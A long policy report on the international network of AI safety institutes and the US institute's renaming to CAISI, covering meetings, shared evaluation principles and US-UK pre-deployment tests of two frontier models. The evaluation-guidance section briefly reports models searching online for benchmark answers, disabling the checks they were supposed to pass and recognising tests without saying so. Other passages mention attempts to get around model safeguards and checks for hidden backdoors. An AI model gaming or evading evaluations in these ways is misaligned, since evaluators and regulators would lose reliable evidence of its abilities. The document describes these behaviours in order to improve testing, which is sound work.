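President Trump took office on 20 January and revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as Reuters reported in *Trump, DeepSeek in focus as nations gather at Paris AI summit* (2025). Biden had used that order to give NIST much of its AI work, including the report on synthetic content. The US Department of Commerce had written in May 2024 that NIST launched US AISI "at President Biden's direction". The revocation ended that direction, but it did not close the institute or remove NIST's older legal powers to study measurement and write voluntary guidance. US AISI could continue the same kind of work for as long as the new Commerce Secretary wanted it to.

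On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to strengthen American dominance in AI. Officials had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, and suspend, revise or cancel anything that conflicted with the new policy. The order also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. It did not mention US AISI or the network. Until the plan came out in July, the institute's staff had no presidential instruction to continue their international work, and they could not be sure that it would survive the review.

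### Who represented the United States in Paris?

The network held its second meeting in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit. Four days earlier, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled plans to send Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including US AISI staff. It cited three unnamed sources, two of them familiar with Washington's plans. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation. The White House science office confirmed that it was sending Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior adviser on AI.

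According to AISI Japan's *AISIの今年度の取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2025), a progress report made to the Japanese government six weeks after the network's meeting, US AISI did attend, but only online, even though the United States hosted and chaired the two-hour directors' meeting. The State Department and the White House also took part. The report does not name the American officials, so Parker and Krishnan may or may not have been among them.

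According to AISI Japan, the members intended to keep the network's meetings going. The United States added collaboration with business to the agenda. Some participants thought the network should first clarify the purpose of its meetings, and the members agreed to concentrate on technical matters. They hardly discussed how to admit new members. The following morning, Japan and Singapore ran a technical workshop on testing at LNE, the French measurement laboratory.

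These results were modest, but the network's meeting favored joint work much more than the US position at the summit did. Vance told the summit he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to SiliconANGLE's *Paris AI Summit* (2025), the United States and the United Kingdom then refused to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which sixty nations signed. In *The Paris Summit*, the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, asked whether the world was saying goodbye to global AI safety.

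The refusal is poor evidence that the US was leaving the network. The declaration was a political text much wider in scope than the network, and the British government, which also refused to sign it, went on to take a larger part in the network. The cancelled trips are better evidence of a change, because they show that the administration was willing to be represented by diplomats and White House staff at a meeting designed for technical experts.

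### A smaller American team

Elizabeth Kelly left US AISI the same week as the Reuters report, or shortly before it. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with little job protection. US AISI was barely a year old, so it was bound to employ many of them. There appears to be no public figure for how many people it eventually lost.

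The only staff estimate from these months is in *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて*, by Akiko Murakami (2025), the head of Japan's institute. In July she estimated that the American institute had about 30 people, a sixth of the 180 she gave for the British institute, and was aiming for about 80. She put the EU AI Office at about 90. Her American figure may have been out of date, because she still used the institute's old name.

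The shortage outlasted the upheaval of early 2025. In June 2026, City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* argued that CAISI had the right focus but needed more capacity. The magazine belongs to the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank that is not hostile to the administration's aims.

The United States took no part in the third joint testing exercise. The Korean institute's slides show that the members planned it for April to July 2025, when Lutnick was deciding what the American institute was for. This may help to explain the US absence, because a small team under reorganisation had to be selective and a joint exercise takes a lot of experts' time, but no official has given that reason.

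### Lutnick's six tasks for CAISI

Lutnick announced the change on 3 June in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Most of the six tasks Lutnick gave it had some precedent at US AISI.

| CAISI's task | Nearest counterpart at US AISI |
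|---|---|
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems with the rest of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Voluntary guidance, with safety as the broader aim |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Voluntary agreements and similar tests |
| Assess American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | No close counterpart |
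| Look for security flaws, hidden "backdoors" and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems | No close counterpart, though TRAINS was meant to stop adversaries misusing American technology |
| Coordinate evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | TRAINS |
| Represent US interests abroad, guard against foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of AI standards | Leading the network and promoting compatible tests |

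In the second task, Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". US AISI and its partner agencies had already chosen these subjects, so the list changed little. The word "demonstrable" could matter more. It may only require good evidence of how a model causes harm, but it could also limit CAISI to risks that someone has already demonstrated. CAISI would then start studying some risks too late, since one purpose of testing is to find out whether a suspected danger exists. Raimondo had mentioned experts' fears of human extinction in her San Francisco speech, and under the stricter reading CAISI would not study that risk.

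The third and fourth tasks were a new direction for the institute. US AISI had mainly tested the models of American companies that agreed to cooperate. CAISI would also examine the products of rivals that had made no such agreement, and report on how widely other countries were adopting them. It could test a model without the developer's consent if the model was open-weight or on public sale. Lutnick also expected CAISI to work with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips and could use information about how capable Chinese models are.

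In explaining the change, Lutnick complained that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Yet he also promised that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". The next day, Paulo Carvao of Harvard's Kennedy School called the language "somewhat contradictory" (Carvao, 2025). Lutnick's complaint was also odd because companies were free to ignore US AISI's advice.

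### Guarding against foreign regulation

CAISI's sixth task was to represent the United States abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. It would also work with another part of NIST "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Lutnick did not mention the network or any allies.

Biden's officials had shared the worry behind this instruction, that American companies would face a patchwork of rules. To prevent that, they had relied on tests that the members developed together, whereas Lutnick wanted American methods to prevail and other countries to impose fewer rules.

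Mark Latonero was US AISI's head of international engagement. According to NIST's *Mark Latonero*, his role was to help achieve "globally aligned approaches to guidance, testing and standards development" and to build partnerships with other countries' institutes. A common American method might suit both Latonero's old brief and Lutnick's new one. The two briefs would conflict if the members preferred a British or Singaporean method, because alignment would then require the US to adopt it.

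The instruction also made CAISI's position in the network more delicate. One of its nine partners, the EU AI Office, enforces a law that applies to American developers. If CAISI advised the members that a certain test was unreliable, the office might have to ask whether this was a scientific judgement or an attempt to spare American companies a test they disliked. Both could be true, and CAISI could best answer the suspicion with good technical evidence.

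On the other hand, the sixth task gave the administration a reason to stay in the network. A government that wants to influence other countries' rules has little to gain by leaving a body where those countries' testers compare methods. NIST also presented the change more mildly than Lutnick had. NIST (2025), a slide for its outside advisory committee that month, mentioned CAISI's service to industry and its continued place inside NIST, but did not mention foreign regulation or American dominance.

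### What continued and what Commerce dropped

Commerce kept the organisation, its home in NIST and its reliance on voluntary cooperation. The centre would still evaluate the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems while giving more attention to their commercial potential, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). At least one group that favours AI safeguards, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was relieved. In the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and took it as a sign of bipartisan support.

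Some of the people and structures around the institute also stayed in place. Latonero was still representing the United States at the network in July. TRAINS continued, as did a consortium of more than 280 organisations that NIST had brought together in 2023 to help develop AI guidelines. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST renamed the consortium only in 2026, when it opened it to new members and cited the AI Action Plan and Trump's January 2025 order as reasons for its work. That order had earlier put the institute's work in doubt. The consortium's task groups in 2026 covered chemical and biological security, evaluation methods, and problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information.

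The most visible loss was the word "safety", which Lutnick used only in the institute's former name. His list of six tasks also omitted synthetic content, the first of the network's three topics in San Francisco, and the network's aim of including countries at all levels of development. The list does not prove that CAISI stopped all work on these subjects, but its staff could no longer cite an instruction to do it. When the other nine members published their research agenda on synthetic content in July, the lack of American support was consistent with CAISI's new priorities.

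### Vancouver and the AI Action Plan

The members met again in Vancouver in mid-July, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* that the name changes in Britain and America had by then caused speculation about the network's future. The United States attended. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed it among nine members present, with only Kenya absent, and named Latonero in the group photograph.

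According to AISI Japan, Biden administration officials in San Francisco had argued for meeting alongside academic conferences and had suggested this one as a venue. The other members followed the suggestion even though that administration had since left office.

According to Kim Myung-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, the members agreed in Vancouver that their governments' increasingly different approaches to AI should not stop them from working together (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). THE AI reported that the United States wanted to replace "Safety" in the network's name with "Standards", while the United Kingdom preferred "Security", each proposing the word from its own institute's new title. Japan, Singapore and South Korea opposed any change, so the members postponed the decision until their next meeting in December.

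With this proposal, the United States was clearly trying to make the network resemble CAISI, and it failed at first. Britain supported removing "safety" but not the American replacement. The network works by consensus, so three institutes with much smaller governments behind them could block both changes. The name the members eventually chose contained neither "safety" nor the word the United States had proposed.

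The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, a few days after the Vancouver meeting. Under the plan, CAISI would work with developers to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, and would look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. It would also study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions and censor their answers. At least twice a year, it would bring federal agencies and researchers together to share lessons on evaluation. The plan strongly endorsed a body that had been under review for six months, and made its closure much less likely.

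The plan was harsher on international organisations. It supported cooperation between like-minded countries, but said too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies. It listed the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that had proposed rules for AI, but did not list the network. It called for the United States to use its position in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for approaches that suited American values and encouraged innovation.

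This policy did not require the United States to leave. The network writes no rules, and its members are American allies or partners and do not include China, so most of the plan's criticisms did not apply to it. In February 2026 NIST used the plan's language to explain why CAISI took part, saying it was to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also cited Lutnick's direction of June 2025. It did not mention the ten members' purpose in founding the network, which was to reach a common understanding of safety risks.

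### What happened to the American chair?

The United States kept the chair in name until its term was due to end in November 2025. The launch documents did not state the length of the term, but AISI Japan said that the United States would chair the network for one year and that, after six months, the members would choose a vice-chair country to serve for a year as well. The members had planned a short first term from the beginning, so Britain did not take over as a punishment for American neglect or because Washington suddenly resigned.

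The arrangement worked badly in the meantime because nobody replaced Kelly as chair. The Korea AI Safety Institute noted in its slides that the network's leadership was undecided from the Paris summit until July, although the same slides list the United States as the chair country. THE AI reported that Oliver Ilott, the director of UK AISI, had expressed interest in the post at the Paris meeting. The members chose him in Vancouver, with his term to start in November.

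Japanese officials still described the United States as the chair after that decision. Murakami did so on 23 July, and her institute, AISI Japan, did so on 1 August in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025). Both presentations also list the United Kingdom as running the secretariat. The network's founding documents do not mention a secretariat, so this may only mean that British officials organised meetings and circulated papers. But a country that handles the agenda and correspondence can have more practical influence than an absent chair. The British were doing that work before they formally took over.

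The evidence for the handover is reasonably consistent but has weaknesses. THE AI and Yoo are not fully independent sources, since both had spoken to Kim and published on 24 July. THE AI wrongly dated the Paris summit to May, and the Japanese slides give the correct dates for the San Francisco meeting in one place but 10 and 11 November in others. These mistakes don't affect the main point, since Japanese and Korean officials separately recorded that the United States was still chair in the middle of 2025.

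Ilott was due to begin as chair in November, but it is less certain whether that happened. In December the UK government announced that Britain "now takes on" the role of Network Coordinator as part of the network's wider changes. The members may have delayed the transfer until they met in San Diego, or Ilott may have been chair for a few weeks before the title changed, and no public document from November shows which.

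### Retreat or refocusing?

Critics saw the renaming as a retreat from safety. In July, Carvao (2025) described a choice between two visions of AI governance, one concerned with long-term risks and public accountability, the other with "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". In his view, Lutnick had moved the United States from the first to the second. The administration responded, in Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan, that the government would still test for serious dangers but would concentrate on national security and stop hindering the industry.

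The administration has the stronger argument about the institute's domestic work. It kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, left the centre inside NIST and gave it more to do. But Carvao is right that the purpose changed. Assessing risks on the public's behalf may conflict with serving as the industry's main contact, for instance when a test shows that an American company should delay a profitable product.

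The case for a retreat is stronger within the network. The United States had helped lead the pilot test in 2024, but by July 2025 it had withheld its name from a research agenda and stayed out of a joint test that all nine other members joined. Its institute had followed one meeting from a distance and had left the chair's seat empty for months. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, November 2025) credited UK AISI with leading or jointly leading many of the network's activities, and argued that British policy had shifted away from safety to match American priorities. If so, the United States still influenced the network's direction through the UK, which did more of the work.

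Some of the decline began under Biden, when the members divided up their work in San Francisco. According to AISI Japan, Australia and Canada took charge of synthetic content, Singapore and Japan of testing, and the United Kingdom and the EU of risk assessment. The Korea AI Safety Institute also listed the United States among the leaders on testing at that time, but AISI Japan did not list it as leading any track. The founders had spread the work widely enough for it to continue without much American help, which protected the network when the United States lost interest but also made it easier for the United States to do less.

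The administration's account is hardest to reconcile with the cyber half of the third exercise. Cybersecurity is the first risk on Lutnick's list, and the UK and the EU were both taking part. If the United States was simply concentrating on security, it had more reason to join this exercise than any other part of the network's work. The timing is a partial defence, because the exercise was already under way when Lutnick set out CAISI's tasks in June. CAISI's next major contribution to the network came in December, when it hosted the other members in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations, a subject much closer to its new mandate.

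## What has the network worked on since it was renamed in December 2025?

Since December 2025, the members have worked mainly on how to test AI models well. They agreed on eight principles of evaluation in February 2026 and in July completed a guide for outside testers that draws heavily on an American draft. They do not appear to have published another joint test or anything new on synthetic content.

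### San Diego and the new name

CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in the first week of December 2025. Researchers and companies joined them for workshops, mostly about automated evaluations, in which software scores the answers. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), the institutes' directors also discussed at length what makes a good evaluation, and concluded that a test should suit the setting in which people will use a system and resemble what its real users do.

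The members confirmed their new name at the same meeting. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British announcement uses "safety" only in the old name, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about trust instead. Five months earlier, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources had still described the purpose of the Vancouver meeting as advancing "AI safety science".

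The UK government attributed the change to the group's "evolving priorities" and did not say who had asked for it, so the US role has to be inferred. In Vancouver the United States and Britain had both wanted to drop "Safety" but had proposed different replacements. The final name used neither and looks like a compromise. It suits the American institute because measurement is NIST's speciality. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that in May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and universities. American support for the change is therefore very likely, but there is no evidence that Washington demanded it.

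*International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, described a change of mandate as well as name. The British called it a "re-focus", which is probably more accurate. The members do not seem to have replaced their 2024 mission statement, so a common understanding of safety risks is presumably still one of their aims.

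Britain holds the role of Network Coordinator as a country, whereas the old chair was an individual. The post therefore does not fall vacant when an official leaves, as the chair did after Elizabeth Kelly's departure. The members had chosen Oliver Ilott as the next chair, but by December UK AISI had an interim director, Adam Beaumont. AISI wrote that as coordinator "in 2026" it would lead work to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance. The 2024 documents include no comparable task for the American chair. AISI's mention of a single year suggests a fixed term, but the members have not announced who will coordinate the network in 2027.

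### Eight points of agreement

On 13 February 2026, the members published eight areas of consensus and five open questions from their San Diego discussions.

Part of the consensus is that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, including whether to measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance. They should also make sure their results are statistically sound and apply outside the test. For example, a bank that wants to know how well a model handles complaints should test it with the tools and spending limits its branches will have.

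The members also want evaluators to check their work, even when money is short, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did. Technical faults in the members' third joint exercise had shown the need for such checks.

The members agreed that when reporting results, evaluators should explain their methods and choices in enough detail for others to repeat the test, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and describe each evaluation separately. If an evaluator combined a chemistry test and a hacking test into one score, a minister could not tell which ability had improved.

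Finally, evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. This point probably did not come from the United States. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists CAISI's own open questions about testing. The list covers many of the same subjects, including validity, uncertainty and reporting, but not languages. Singapore and Japan are more likely sources, since they had led the multilingual tests.

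Most of these principles would be familiar in any laboratory, but the joint statement still had some value because many published AI evaluations do not follow them. Keller and her colleagues complained that some reports omit even basic expressions of uncertainty, such as error bars.

### Five open questions, and one worked through

The members could not agree on how much flexibility to allow in a standard report template, or on what evaluators should do first when they lack time and money. They were also unsure how much to publish about a dangerous ability, how to test a whole system rather than the model inside it, and whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm.

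An institute that wants to know whether an AI model makes ransomware attacks more likely could use a risk model to divide the attack into steps: getting a password, moving through the victim's computer network, locking the files and collecting a payment. If amateurs usually get stuck while moving through the network, an AI model that writes good phishing emails adds little danger, and the institute should test whether it can help with that step instead. Without the risk model, the institute might give the AI model a general programming test and have no way to connect the score with the likelihood of an attack.

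However, the risk model might be wrong. If criminals used AI to attack in a way nobody had thought of, a test designed around the old sequence of steps would miss it. Many evaluations also have nothing to do with risk. A company comparing translation software does not need a risk model, and the members noted that public benchmarks often just measure performance.

The answer seems to depend on whether the evaluator is making a claim about danger, which needs some account of how the harm would happen, or a claim about ability, which does not. It is still surprising that the members left the question open, because in November 2024 they had agreed that a risk assessment should trace a risk from the laboratory to the eventual harm. The Korea AI Safety Institute also listed threat modelling, a similar technique, in the plans for the third joint exercise. Leaving the question open is compatible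 with the 2024 agreement, because an evaluation is only one part of a risk assessment, but the members had become more cautious about the connection between the two.

### How Washington and London presented the consensus

NIST and the British institute, AISI, each published an account of the February consensus. NIST wrote that CAISI had hosted the San Diego meeting and, inaccurately, that it had founded the network, but did not mention that Britain was now the coordinator. AISI mentioned Britain's new role but not who had hosted the meeting.

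They also gave different reasons for the work. In the British version, shared methods build trust in AI and help people adopt it with confidence. In the American version, CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. NIST added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for good measurement science in the network.

None of the eight areas mentions American values or authoritarian governments. NIST did not explain how the network would counter authoritarian influence, but the tasks it took from the AI Action Plan suggest one way. According to a presentation to its advisory committee (NIST, 2026), they include developing the science of evaluation and testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. If the network's members agreed on evaluation methods, other countries might find the results of those tests more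 convincing. NIST may also have been thinking of competition over standards, since a testing method shared by ten allied members is harder for China to displace. Or the language about values and authoritarian influence may have been written mainly to show Congress and the White House that the network served the administration's policy.

NIST called the agreement a "preliminary consensus" and wrote that it reflected many of CAISI's existing efforts, such as NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks that CAISI had released two weeks earlier. The timing suggests a strong American influence, but the members had met in San Diego almost two months before the draft's release, so CAISI could also have learned from the other institutes.

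### New Delhi and Seoul

The members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 to compare lessons, try their methods on real uses of AI and choose priorities for the next phase. Both governments mentioned these plans, but no public account of the meeting has been found. The papers from the Seoul meeting five months later refer to the February consensus but not to any decision from New Delhi.

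Companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting in July. Members demonstrated their testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents. They also published papers on three of the open questions from February.

Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, pointing out that the same weakness can do different kinds of damage in different products. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay the wrong refund. Evaluators should therefore test a copy of the real product, with its tools, filters and memory, on the kinds of requests it will receive. For an agent, they should also check whether it did what it claimed to have done.

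The Singapore AI Safety Institute acknowledged that such tests have a serious drawback because their results are hard to compare across products. A realistic test of a bank's chatbot, for example, may reveal little about anything else. This is awkward for a network that the United States founded partly to make test results comparable between countries. Benchmark scores for bare models are easy to compare, but they may reveal little about how the bank's chatbot behaves. The institute suggested shared reporting standards as a partial solution.

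Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible. It said evaluators should explain their aims and methods but could withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons or instructions for getting around safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to first ask which results would change the decision their work will inform. They can then run a quick test and investigate further only if it finds something. AISI summarised all three papers.

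*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists a post from the EU AI Office among the other contributions to the series, but none from the United States. The papers give the views of individual institutes, so they do not settle the questions for the whole network.

By mid-October 2026 there was no sign of a later meeting or joint publication. The most closely related new document is the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), dated 12 October. In it, the institute proposes to work with developers on safer ways of building the most capable models, because some risks now arise before a model is finished, and names CAISSI as an existing partner. The work follows a commitment by the British prime minister in September and is not a network project.

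### The first best practice guidance

The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for the Seoul meeting. The 20-page guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for businesses or governments. It covers capability tests that use existing questions and automatic scoring, which the members expect to be among the first tests a new evaluator will run.

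If a government housing department asks an evaluator whether a model could answer tenants' legal questions, the evaluator should first define exactly what to measure. "Correct answers to written questions from tenants" is specific enough, but "knowledge of housing law" is too vague. The evaluator should also state what the test leaves out, such as drafting court papers. Finally, it should separate abilities that could be confused, such as knowledge of the law and comprehension of the lease, since a failure in either could produce a wrong answer.

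The next step is to look for a suitable benchmark. The evaluator should read some of the questions, check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model could have seen the answers in training. A bar exam might be available, but the evaluator would need evidence that passing it predicts how well the model helps tenants. The scores of human housing advisers would be a useful comparison.

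The evaluator then designs the procedure, balancing comparability, realism and cost. The members say that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but do not always need to give every model the same prompt. If the department wants to know the best that each model can do, each should have a prompt that suits it. In the pilot test, each institute wrote its own prompt for the reading questions. The guidance does not establish that any of those prompts was correct, but an evaluator who follows it would have to explain the choice.

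If an evaluator tries 20 prompts and reports the best score, part of that score will be due to luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 400 questions, the evaluator might use 4 to explore the model's behaviour, 296 to improve the prompt, and 100 for the final test. The members suggest using 70 to 80 per cent for improving the prompt and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test, but only as a rule of thumb. On a benchmark of 40 questions, that split would leave 8 to 12 for the final test.

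Evaluators should run the model several times on each question and choose carefully how to combine the attempts. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a question correctly and makes nine independent attempts. Three common scoring rules give very different results:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the attempts | 0.3 | 30% |
| At least one correct attempt ("pass@9") | 1 − 0.7⁹ | 96% |
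| Most attempts correct | Chance of five or more successes in nine | 10% |

An institute worried about hackers might use the second rule, because a hacker can keep trying until something works. The housing department should prefer the first or third, since a tenant will probably ask only once.

If a language model scores the answers, people should check a representative sample. The members mention a technique called prediction-powered inference, which uses the sample to correct the judge's average:

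corrected score = judge's score on all answers + (people's score on the sample − judge's score on the sample)

Suppose the judge accepts 82 per cent of 1,000 answers. People check 100 of the 1,000 and accept 70, where the judge had accepted 80. The corrected score is 82 + (70 − 80) = 72 per cent. The network's third exercise suggests making this correction separately for each language, because the judges did not err in the same direction in every language.

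The evaluator should label each version of the test code, start with a small trial, and keep full records of the model's answers and the judge's decisions. The records should include the model version and the company that ran it, because companies may run the same model with different settings and get different results. An unexpectedly low score may mean the model was not working properly.

The members also advise evaluators to look for cheating. Models have searched for benchmark answers online and disabled the checks they were supposed to pass. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a normal-looking transcript does not show that the model was unaware of the test. The members recommend reporting final results with a margin of error. For a score of 70 per cent on 100 questions, the margin is about nine percentage points either way, so a model that scores 75 per cent is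 not clearly better.

### What the members took from NIST AI 800-2

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the American draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. CAISI wrote the draft for technical staff at AI developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators, drawing on its experience of testing models with American developers. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

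The network's guidance closely follows the first two parts of the American text, with almost the same headings. The members refer readers to that text about ten times and credit it for the three principles behind the test procedure. They cite it as a draft, so NIST could still change it.

The guidance has no equivalent of the third part because the members excluded the interpretation of results. Yet their 2024 mission statement gave shared ways of interpreting tests as its only example under "Guidance". An evaluator who wants help with reporting has to turn to the February principles or NIST.

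Most of the additions came from other members. The British institute supplied the method of dividing the questions into three sets and the term "capability elicitation", which NIST calls "performance optimisation". The advice on choosing metrics and controlling costs came from Singapore's guide to testing AI products. According to a footnote, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so a company could use some of this advice to help meet European rules. The members also cited CAISI's work on cheating and a paper by staff of the British and American institutes on analysing test records.

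The guidance does not cite any of the network's three joint tests, although these had produced direct evidence about prompts, judges and faulty test software. It also gives no advice on translation, and it mentions languages only in its introduction, despite the principle the members had agreed in February.

The United States therefore had a large influence on the content, but through its own domestic document. It is not public who drafted the network's version. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recorded that Australia had contributed, and Britain had promised to lead the writing.

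### How the agenda changed

| Subject | In 2024 | In 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable tests | A pilot test by three institutes | Agreed principles and the first guidance | Kept, and now the main subject |
| Many languages | A test in fourteen languages | One of eight principles, with no practical advice in the guidance | Kept in principle |
| Synthetic content | One of three tracks, with more than $11 million in pledges | Not in the principles or the guidance | Faded |
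| Risk assessment | One of three tracks, with a joint statement | The use of risk models is an open question | Faded |
| Inclusion | One of four areas of work | Guidance that non-members can use, but no programme for them | Faded |
| Outside evaluators | Consulted on research and testing | The intended readers of the guidance | New priority |
| AI agents | Not one of the three tracks | The next subject for guidance | New priority |

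Guidance on agents is a new priority, but the members had already tested agents in the third joint exercise in 2025. The attention to outside evaluators is a bigger change, because in 2024 the members wrote mostly about what government institutes would do together. In 2026 they were writing instructions for other organisations.

### Agreement at what price?

The narrower agenda probably made agreement easier. By 2026 the American institute had orders to resist burdensome foreign regulation, while the EU AI Office had a law to enforce. They could hardly agree on how much risk a company may take, but both needed to know whether a test score was reliable. In 2025 the United States had left its name off the research agenda on synthetic content, but the 2026 guidance lists it among the ten members and draws on its work.

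In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay called the network "one of the most tangible policy innovations" to come from the AI summits. Finlay leads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. She wanted governments to strengthen the network and connect it with the UN's scientific panel on AI. Her argument supports keeping the network but doesn't specifically defend its smaller agenda.

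The case against the change is that the members kept the methods but dropped the goal for which they had founded the network, a common understanding of safety risks. In 2024 the Atlantic Council hoped that the institutes would develop consistent criteria for evaluating risk and benchmarks for safety. The 2026 guidance excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things. An evaluator could use it to establish that a model correctly answers 80 per cent of questions about pathogens, but would still not know whether the model would answer a terrorist, whether an amateur would learn more from the model than from a search engine, or what score should worry a government.

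The members can fairly reply that they had to start somewhere, and that a government cannot judge a risk from an unreliable score. They wrote that they might cover the excluded subjects in future publications. Individual members also still work on serious dangers outside the network. In May 2026, for example, Britain and Australia agreed to share information about how advanced AI could help cyberattackers, according to the British government announcement *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (DSIT). But such agreements also support the critics, because they suggest that governments take their most sensitive questions to one trusted partner rather than to all nine.

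The planned guidance on agents will be a better test of the narrower agenda. An agent can send money or break into a computer network, so it will be hard to write useful advice about testing agents without discussing safeguards and how much harm is acceptable.

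## Which other channels has the United States used for the same work?

The United States has tested models bilaterally with Britain, signed technology deals with individual governments and made agreements with AI developers. The tests with Britain and the developer agreements gave the US institute access to models before their release, which the network cannot offer. The technology deals cover work on measurement and standards that overlaps with the network's, but they commit the governments to very little.

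### Two unreleased models, two institutes

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested two models before their developers released them. The first was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes ran separate but complementary tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get around its safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release. NIST did not report whether Anthropic changed anything as a result.

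The other model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same subjects except safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

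The table gives each model's score, with the best score among the older models used for comparison in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| US: improving other AI models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

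NIST's web summary gives o1's score in the British hacking test as 36%, but its technical report, *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), gives 46%. The lower figure is the same as Sonnet's score, so someone may have copied it by mistake.

The American hacking challenges came from Cybench, which the network later used as well. US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. By this measure o1 solved 45% of the challenges, while its average success rate over single attempts was 35%. With only 40 challenges, the standard error on the 45% figure is about eight percentage points, so o1's ten-point lead over the comparison models could partly be luck. However, o1 solved every challenge that any of those models had solved and three more, all in cryptography, which makes the lead more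 convincing.

In biology, US AISI found that Sonnet usually did much worse than human experts on multiple-choice questions about research tasks. When staff gave it bioinformatics software, it sometimes did better than the experts. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model.

The institutes warned that their results did not show whether a model was safe to release. They had limited time, and the early version of o1 had trouble using software tools. Staff rewrote the prompts, helped the model recover from errors and ran the tests again, but real users would have months to find better techniques.

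### Why developers' consent and secrecy favour small groups

The network's exercises partly overlapped in subject matter with the US-British tests, since both used Cybench. The more important difference is the choice of models. The network's pilot studied testing methods using Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download, so Meta could not have taken back the copies if the members had found something dangerous. The US-British tests covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which could still delay or change them when the two institutes reported their findings.

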